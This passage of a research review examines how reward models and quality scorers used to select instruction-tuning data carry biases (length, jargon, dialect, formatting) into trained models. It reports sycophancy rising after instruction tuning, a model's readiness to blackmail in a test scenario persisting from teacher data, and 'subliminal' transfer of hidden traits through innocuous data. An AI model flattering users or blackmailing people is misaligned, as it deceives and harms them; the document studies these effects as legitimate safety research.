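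The reward models disagreed with the majority vote on about 13% of the pairs for lists, but on more than half for jargon and for vagueness. Their higher scores for lists therefore largely match the voters' preferences, while their higher scores for jargon and vague claims are errors by the voters' standard.

The training comparisons leaned the same way on jargon, but only slightly. In a sample of 2,500, when just one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5%. A reward model turns a score difference $\delta$ into a probability of preference:

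$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}}$$

A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a difference of only about 0.18 in log-odds. But if two answers differ only in jargon, a model that has learned this small bonus for jargon will score the one with jargon higher every time. A test that counts only which answer wins can therefore make a slight preference look strong. In data selection, the bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the other differences between examples.

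Removing a reward model's preference for longer responses can also make the model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes human preference judgments as systematically confounded by length, and cites earlier work on two methods of reducing the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

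*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct answer in a short and a long version, averaging 171 and 477 words. One of the models was an older one from OpenAssistant, apparently the one used to select data for MoDS. It did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually chose the long correct answer. Several newer models, by contrast, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data chosen to remove the bias toward long answers.

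On ordinary responses, the older model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that over-corrected, it was still 0.27. An auditor who looked only at correlation would have concluded that this model favours long answers, but the longer responses in that collection may often have been better.

Fein and colleagues found other clear errors. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. On questions the models had ranked correctly without a suggestion, they chose a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when a user suggested it. Scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

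Reward models get some of their preferences from the pretrained language models they are built on, rather than from the annotators or the comparison data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes training reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The resulting reward models still differed systematically in the values they favoured.

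Other audits test whose language and opinions reward models favour. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) paired texts in African American Language with versions in White Mainstream English. Reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts and often gave them lower scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested reward models with opinions on controversial topics. The models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a group's perspective did not fully solve this.

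The loss of accuracy on African American Language is an error by any standard. A low score for the dialect itself might match some annotators' taste, but a developer could still have good reason to reject that score, so agreement with people can't always determine whether a score is acceptable.

### How far people agree

In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students choosing between two responses agreed nearly 80% of the time, about as often as the raters in the LIMA study. LLM annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but that may only be because they share the same tendencies.

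Raw agreement overstates how much two raters have in common, because some of it would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with human labels on MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance alone doesn't explain so large a gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figures leave out the pairs that people called a tie, and MT-Bench has many of them.

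Crowdworkers can disagree much more. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 of them rated 900 assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.320 between individual workers and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the average worker score. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, the researchers tended to side with o3, but they had set up o3 as the judge themselves, so their view is not independent.

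Experts can agree well on narrower questions. It is probably easier to agree on whether a reply soothes someone than on whether it is good. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored emotional-support replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem. Two LLM judges' agreement with the experts' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72.

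Crowdworkers' ratings may also measure something different from the ratings of the people they stand in for. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers the coding of texts into research categories, not the rating of responses. On material from 14 papers, crowdworkers' agreement with the three reference coders averaged 0.199, against 0.329 for language models, and the models were closer to the reference coders for 11 of the papers. But more expertise doesn't guarantee a single right score. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to study, not merely as noise.

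### A scorer built to share experts' taste

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Ranking*, deliberately put human preference into the selection rule. They distrusted GPT models as judges and wanted a scorer that reflected the preferences of professional language experts. Their method, CaR, uses a small model (550 million parameters) trained on Alpaca pairs that linguists had revised to make them more fluent, accurate and coherent. They kept 2,541 pairs that the linguists had changed markedly, and held back a tenth of these for testing.

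On the test pairs, the scorer preferred the experts' version 84.25% of the time, compared with 63.19% for GPT-4 and 57.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 favoured the original, which an earlier OpenAI model had written, in 62.2% of its errors, or about 23% of all pairs. In its other errors, it missed the experts' changes.

These results support the suspicion that GPT-4 rates GPT-style text more highly, but CaR's scorer had an advantage in this comparison. It was trained on revisions from the same project, so it could have succeeded partly by recognising signs of editing. In a fairer test, experts compared two models' answers to 80 new questions. The scorer agreed with the experts 78.12% of the time and GPT-4 65.00%. The difference is about ten questions, which is only weak evidence that the scorer matches expert judgement better.

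The experts' preferences are unusually easy to inspect. Those who evaluated models for the paper came from the language service centre of an international company and had an average of 12.57 years' experience. Their criteria penalise verbose repetition, but also a lack of richness or emotional feedback. Ge and colleagues suspect that the scorer also learned to give higher scores to detailed reasoning. These preferences aren't errors by CaR's own standards, but they could be wrong for a developer whose users want brief technical answers.

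CaR keeps the 1,000 examples with the highest scores and adds the best one from each of 161 clusters. From Alpaca, this gives 1,017 distinct examples. The clusters therefore add only about 17 examples to the top 1,000, and the experts' taste determines nearly the whole selection.

### Correcting errors in the scores

Some rating errors are random. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) proposes a way to estimate their frequency without knowing any true scores. It describes them with a score transition matrix,

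$$T_{ij}=P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$$

which gives the probability that the model rates an example $j$ when it deserves $i$. A model that made no errors would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

The method assumes that an example and its nearest neighbours, measured by embeddings, deserve the same score. If their ratings differ, at least one must be wrong. Suppose there are only two ratings, good and bad. Let $p$ be the share of examples that deserve "good", $a$ the chance that such an example gets that rating, and $b$ the chance that a bad example gets it. The chances that one, two or three neighbouring examples are all rated good are then

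$$m_1=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad m_2=pa^2+(1-p)b^2,\qquad m_3=pa^3+(1-p)b^3$$

The developer can count all three in the data and solve for $p$, $a$ and $b$, assuming $a$ is larger than $b$. With $p=0.5$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, two neighbours are both rated good 42.5% of the time. If the ratings had nothing to do with quality, the figure would be 30%. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses the estimated matrix and the neighbours' ratings to find suspect scores and propose corrections.

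Comparing an example's score with those of its nearest neighbours can remove random errors but not a judge's consistent preferences. ChatGPT marked down the definition of a bicameral legislature for lack of detail. The nearest neighbours of such an example are probably other short definitions marked down for the same reason, so their scores agree and look right. The calculation also assumes that errors in neighbours' ratings are independent and that error rates are the same for every kind of example. A judge biased towards length or layout violates both assumptions.

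The assumption about neighbours is also doubtful, because a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question may be close neighbours but deserve very different scores.

Correction doesn't help when a judge gives nearly every example the same score. Ge and colleagues report that two Qwen models gave more than 1,800 of 2,000 Alpaca-GPT4 examples a perfect score, which leaves almost no basis for ranking them.

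### Filters for pretraining text

Audits of pretraining text filters are only indirect evidence about instruction data, because they concern a different stage of training. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examines a widely used quality filter. It concludes that language systems behave as one would expect if the choice of training text favoured writing by a narrow, powerful sector of society, and that every quality filter adopts some view of whose language is good. Such a filter may do exactly what its designers intended, in which case the objection is to the preference rather than the accuracy of the scores.

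*QuRating* (2024) reports a clearer error. Its raters, which learned from GPT-3.5's judgements, tended to score English Wikipedia articles higher than those in other languages, even though the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to ignore language. The researchers treat this gap as a bias that better methods should remove, though some English articles may contain more facts. The raters also scored books high for writing style and scientific preprints high for expertise, as the researchers expected.

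## Whether selected data carries those preferences into the trained model

A scorer's taste affects users only if it reaches the model they talk to. The scorer has to change the mix of data, and training on that mix has to change how the model behaves. To test this, researchers can compare a model tuned on the selected examples with a random baseline. If $b(\theta)$ measures some behaviour of a trained model, such as the average length of its answers, the effect of selection is

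$$\Delta_b=b(\theta_{\text{selected}})-b(\theta_{\text{random}})$$

and its sign should match the rule's preference. A comparison with the untuned model won't do, because training on almost any instruction data changes how a model writes.

### Answer length

Zhao and colleagues tuned models on the 1,000 longest responses in a pool and reported how long the tuned models' answers were. The table gives average lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0, in the benchmark's units.

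| Base model and pool | Full pool | 1,000 longest responses | 1,000 rated highest by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 850 | 1,866 | 1,156 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 450 | 937 | 502 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 556 | 1,104 | 540 |

Selecting long responses roughly doubled the length of the trained models' answers, and tripled it for Llama-2-7B with Alpaca, from 586 to 1,810. There was no random subset for comparison, but the models trained on examples ChatGPT chose also had only 1,000 examples, so the small training set can't explain most of the difference.

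Selecting by ChatGPT's ratings affected answer length less, and less consistently, than selecting by length did. On Alpaca, it made answers 27% longer for Llama-2-7B and 12% longer for Mistral-7B, but 3% shorter for Llama-2-13B. On Evol-Instruct, it made Llama-2-7B's answers 36% longer. ChatGPT had marked down some correct answers for lacking detail, yet it gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses a score of only 3.5. Its ratings evidently reflected other preferences besides one for detail, which may explain the smaller effect.

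A trained model's answers don't lengthen in proportion to its training responses. LIMA's responses are more than twice as long as Alpaca's 1,000 longest, yet Llama-2-13B's answers were almost the same length after training on either set. Some of the extra length may also be a fault. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, Llama-2-7B's average answer grew from 1,810 to 2,290 tokens, so the lower limit had been cutting some answers off, probably because the model failed to stop.

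*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) also selected the longest responses, but for a different reason. Shen argued that instruction tuning mainly teaches style, so developers should select examples that resemble human conversation, and used response length as a rough sign of that resemblance. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B models tuned on the longest responses in Alpaca, WizardLM and Dolly to models tuned on random subsets of the same size, with winning scores of 1.14 to 1.46. Models tuned on the shortest responses scored 0.15 to 0.21 against models tuned on the full datasets.

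Shen read 50 pairs of answers in which the model tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses had beaten the model tuned on the full dataset, to see whether the winning answers were more detailed. In 33 pairs, both answers met the request about equally well, but GPT-4 rated the winner higher for its detail, and Shen agreed that the detail was helpful. This supports the idea that detail in the selected data carries over into the trained model's answers, although the sample excluded every comparison that the long-response model had lost.

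The experiment provides much less evidence about human style, because an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's responses, including the longest ones. The selection also changed the mix of tasks, since 70% of the chosen Alpaca instructions had "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" as their main verb.

### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, avoided that problem by keeping the prompts fixed. They collected several candidate answers to each prompt and trained on the longest, the least toxic or the one with the most varied vocabulary. As a baseline, they trained on a random candidate. In one version, Llama-2-7B wrote all ten candidates. In another, five different models wrote one each.

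Each cell below gives the model's scores before tuning, after tuning on random candidates and after tuning on selected ones. Length is in tokens, a higher vocabulary score means more variety, and the toxicity score is for the most toxic of several continuations of a prompt.

| Trained model | Candidates from | Length | Vocabulary | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | One model | 196 / 184 / 211 | 56.4 / 63.1 / 72.9 | 71.7 / 68.1 / 50.7 |
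| Mixtral-8x7B | One model | 148 / 290 / 313 | 55.5 / 67.7 / 79.4 | 65.2 / 70.3 / 43.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Five models | 196 / 344 / 326 | 56.4 / 53.8 / 60.9 | 71.7 / 70.5 / 42.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Five models | 148 / 303 / 321 | 55.5 / 55.9 / 64.2 | 65.2 / 72.6 / 42.5 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons with random candidates, selection moved the model in the intended direction. This is the clearest evidence that a selection rule can pass a preference on to a model, but the size of the effect depends on the trait. Training Mixtral on the longest of one model's candidates made its answers 165 tokens longer, but training on random candidates accounts for 142 of those tokens and selection for only 23. For toxicity, training on random candidates made Mixtral slightly worse, so selection produced the whole improvement.

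The paper's introduction reports length gains of up to 116% over the model before tuning. The same model's gain over random candidates is 6%.

Shimabucoro and colleagues also used tuned models as judges. After training on Mixtral's answers, Llama-2-7B chose answers from Mixtral-based models about 2 percentage points more often. If a developer then used the tuned model to rate the next dataset, this preference could carry over into that data, though the base model affected its judgments more than the tuning did.

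### Selecting for a consistent style

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one that designed IFD, uses style itself as the criterion for selecting data. It defines style by linguistic form, such as function words, punctuation and bullet points, and by how surprising a response's content is for its instruction.

One experiment compared three answers to each question: a human answer, a GPT-3.5 rewrite that kept its content, and an answer GPT-3.5 wrote without seeing the human one. On 407 LIMA questions, GPT-4 rated the three sets about equally helpful. The Llama-3-8B model tuned on the human answers won 1.9% of length-controlled comparisons with a GPT-4 model, compared with 3.6% for the model tuned on the rewrites and 5.7% for the one tuned on GPT-3.5's own answers.

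Li and colleagues attribute the result to the greater consistency of machine answers. But a language model judged the comparisons, and it may have favored machine-written prose. Coding tests, which need no judge, gave the same order, with 26.6%, 29.8% and 31.0% of problems solved on the first attempt, so bias in the judge can't be the whole explanation.

SCAR trains a small model to score GPT-3.5's own answer above its rewrite of a human answer, and the rewrite above the human original, as long as both answers being compared pass a quality threshold. When SCAR selected the top 10% of 10,000 human-written Dolly examples, the spread in a measure of vocabulary variety fell from 31.0 to 23.7. The average frequency of layout features such as headings and bullet points rose from 0.25 to 0.60, but its spread nearly doubled, so the selected examples used more formatting but did not use it more consistently.

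These changes are in the training data, and the trained models' win rates don't measure whether their answers also gained bullet points. On a pool of 10,000 examples written by GPT-3.5 under various prompts, training on SCAR's top 10% gave a win rate of 6.61%, against 3.64% for the full pool. Selecting the longest responses worked equally well because it favoured examples from Evol-Instruct, whose responses were the longest.

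When GPT-3.5 had answered every question in a coding pool directly, SCAR beat random selection on Python by 1.2 points with a quarter of the data and had no lead with an eighth. Much of its usual advantage may therefore come from choosing between kinds of writer. Selection can also lower scores on other tests. OLMo-7B models tuned on 2,500 to 10,000 selected examples from Tülu 2 had higher win rates than one tuned on all 320,000, but they scored about 26 on MMLU, close to guessing, while the model tuned on the full set scored 38.6.

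### Bias, dialect and agreement with users

There is little direct evidence on whether quality-based selection changes how a model treats dialects and cultures, its political leaning, its refusals or its readiness to agree with users. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on social bias. They used each of eight rules to choose 10% of the examples, tuned models on those selections, and measured how differently the models wrote about groups defined by profession, gender, politics, race or religion. Lower scores are meant to indicate fairer treatment.

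| Training data | Human-written pool | Synthetic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| Random | 2.42 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT rating | 2.36 | 0.16 |
| Longest | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| SCAR | 2.33 | 0.22 |
| Superfiltering | 0.88 | 0.38 |

All four selection rules scored better than random selection on both pools, so these results give no sign that selection adds bias. But on the human-written pool, SCAR's score was more than twice the full pool's, although Li and colleagues call the two scores comparable.

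The measure is also seriously flawed because it adds the gap in positive language to the gap in negative language. If one group gets 5 points more praise and 5 points less criticism than another, the gaps cancel and the score is zero. In a separate test with prompts about women, SCAR halved the share of toxic answers on the human-written pool (1.66% to 0.83%) but raised it on the synthetic pool (1.66% to 2.50%) and for OLMo (0.28% to 1.11%).

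*Task--Specificity Score* (2026) warns that its selection rule could keep too many examples in dialects or styles to which the scoring model assigns high probability. It presents this as a risk to monitor, not a measured effect. *FineVision* (2025) cites earlier work in which keeping only English image-text pairs from the web made a model worse at understanding other cultures, while its scores on Western-centred benchmarks rose. This is a close parallel, but it concerns filtering web data by language rather than selecting instruction-tuning data.

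*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) recommends structured, itemised refusals to keep a model safe after instruction tuning. A scorer that favours markdown might therefore affect safety without anyone intending it. *T-SHIRT* acknowledges that its selection method doesn't address safety.

More is known about whether models learn to agree with users, but the evidence concerns whole training stages rather than data selection. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and echo their views. On a test of open-ended advice, OLMo 3's sycophancy rate rose from 52.9% in the pretrained model to 83.9% after instruction tuning, and later preference training added only 4 points. But on a test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, all three were less sycophantic after instruction tuning than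 before any fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated a pattern inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were instruction-tuning sets. Many contained personas and words like "pleased" and "glad", so the score may partly reflect a cheerful tone. A developer's choice of datasets could plausibly make a model more sycophantic, but Yang and colleagues did not test a rule for selecting data. Other language models wrote much of the data and may have passed on their own sycophancy.

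### Why dropping examples can fail

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini. The comparison also had no pretrained-only model, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT.

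Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) reports that when fine-tuning data causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show the trait often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. To find out why, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 training data, made several sets of responses to them, each from a different teacher, and tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

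Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, depended mainly on the teacher. So did a readiness to blackmail someone in a contrived test scenario. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not with the original responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Expressions of negative emotion became weaker with the new prompts, whichever teacher wrote the responses.

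The researchers then changed the data for only the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's responses to these prompts with the original ones, date confusion went away, even though Gemini had written all the other responses. Dropping the prompts altogether changed almost nothing. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

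A likely reason is that a replacement response gives the model an example of different behaviour, while deleting an example leaves the model to generalise from the teacher's remaining responses. Google DeepMind couldn't determine whether this generalisation happens because the model infers a whole character or because milder examples of the trait remain.

These filters targeted unwanted traits rather than low quality, but quality-based selection also works by dropping examples, so it too may fail to remove a teacher's habits. However, it usually drops far more examples. The date filter removed about 7% of the prompts, while AlpaGasus removed 82% of Alpaca, and a cut that large can change which habits dominate.

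### Subliminal learning

Another possible reason filters fail is that a trait can pass through data with no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out any reference to the trait and tune a copy of the same original model on 10,000 examples. They then ask the tuned model 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it answers with cats.

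A quality filter based on the text could not catch this, because the numbers look ordinary. But according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although it can transfer between different models if the prompts are broad enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a particular method of fine-tuning.

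Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for its results, partly because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different initial parameters. The Olmo prompts cover many subjects, so that argument is weaker if broad prompts allow transfer between models.

A scorer might pass on a hidden trait without writing any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge with a hidden trait. The student picked up the trait, and the transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges with and without it. They detected no transfer from a judge built on a different model. Instruction-data selection uses each score only to keep or drop an example, and the scorer and the trained model often come from different families.

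### Telling the selector, the teacher and the pool apart

A trait in a trained model may come from the selection rule, from the teacher or from the pool's mix of prompts and sources. Selection can also change which teachers are represented. Suppose teacher $m$ wrote a share $p_m$ of the pool and a share $q_m$ of the selected data. If its responses average $\mu_m$ on some trait in the pool and $\mu_{m,S}$ in the selection, the change in the data's average is

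$$\bar b_S-\bar b_D=\sum_m(q_m-p_m)\,\mu_m+\sum_m q_m\,(\mu_{m,S}-\mu_m)$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the mix of teachers, and the second is the effect of choosing among each teacher's responses. Suppose two teachers each wrote half of a pool, with average lengths of 100 and 300 tokens. A rule takes 90% of its selection from the second teacher, and the responses it picks from each teacher average 20 tokens longer than that teacher's overall average. The average length rises from 200 to 300 tokens, and 80 of the 100 added tokens come from the change in mix. The selection will also contain more of the second teacher's other habits, even though the rule never scored them.

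*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines rules that favour reasoning traces to which a language model assigns high probability. The lowest average score for one teacher, DS-Qwen-32B, was above the highest for any other teacher. A developer using such a rule to find natural-sounding text would in effect be choosing traces by teacher.

The table lists what differed between the trained models in the main comparisons.

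| Comparison | Prompts | Writers of the responses | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Alpaca | Different | One model | Selection rule or tasks |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues, one teacher | Same | One model | Selection rule |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues, five teachers | Same | Five models | Selection rule or mix of teachers |
| Li and colleagues, SCAR on mixed data | Different | One model, under several prompts | Selection rule, tasks or sources |
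| Google DeepMind, replaced responses | Same | Different models | Teacher |

Only the single-teacher experiment isolates the effect of the selection rule, and the criteria there were length, vocabulary and toxicity. Repeating it with a judge's quality rating would test the complaint about human preferences much more directly. Researchers could have one teacher write ten answers to each prompt, train one model on the answers the judge rates highest and another on random ones, and compare the two models' formatting, tone and readiness to agree with users.
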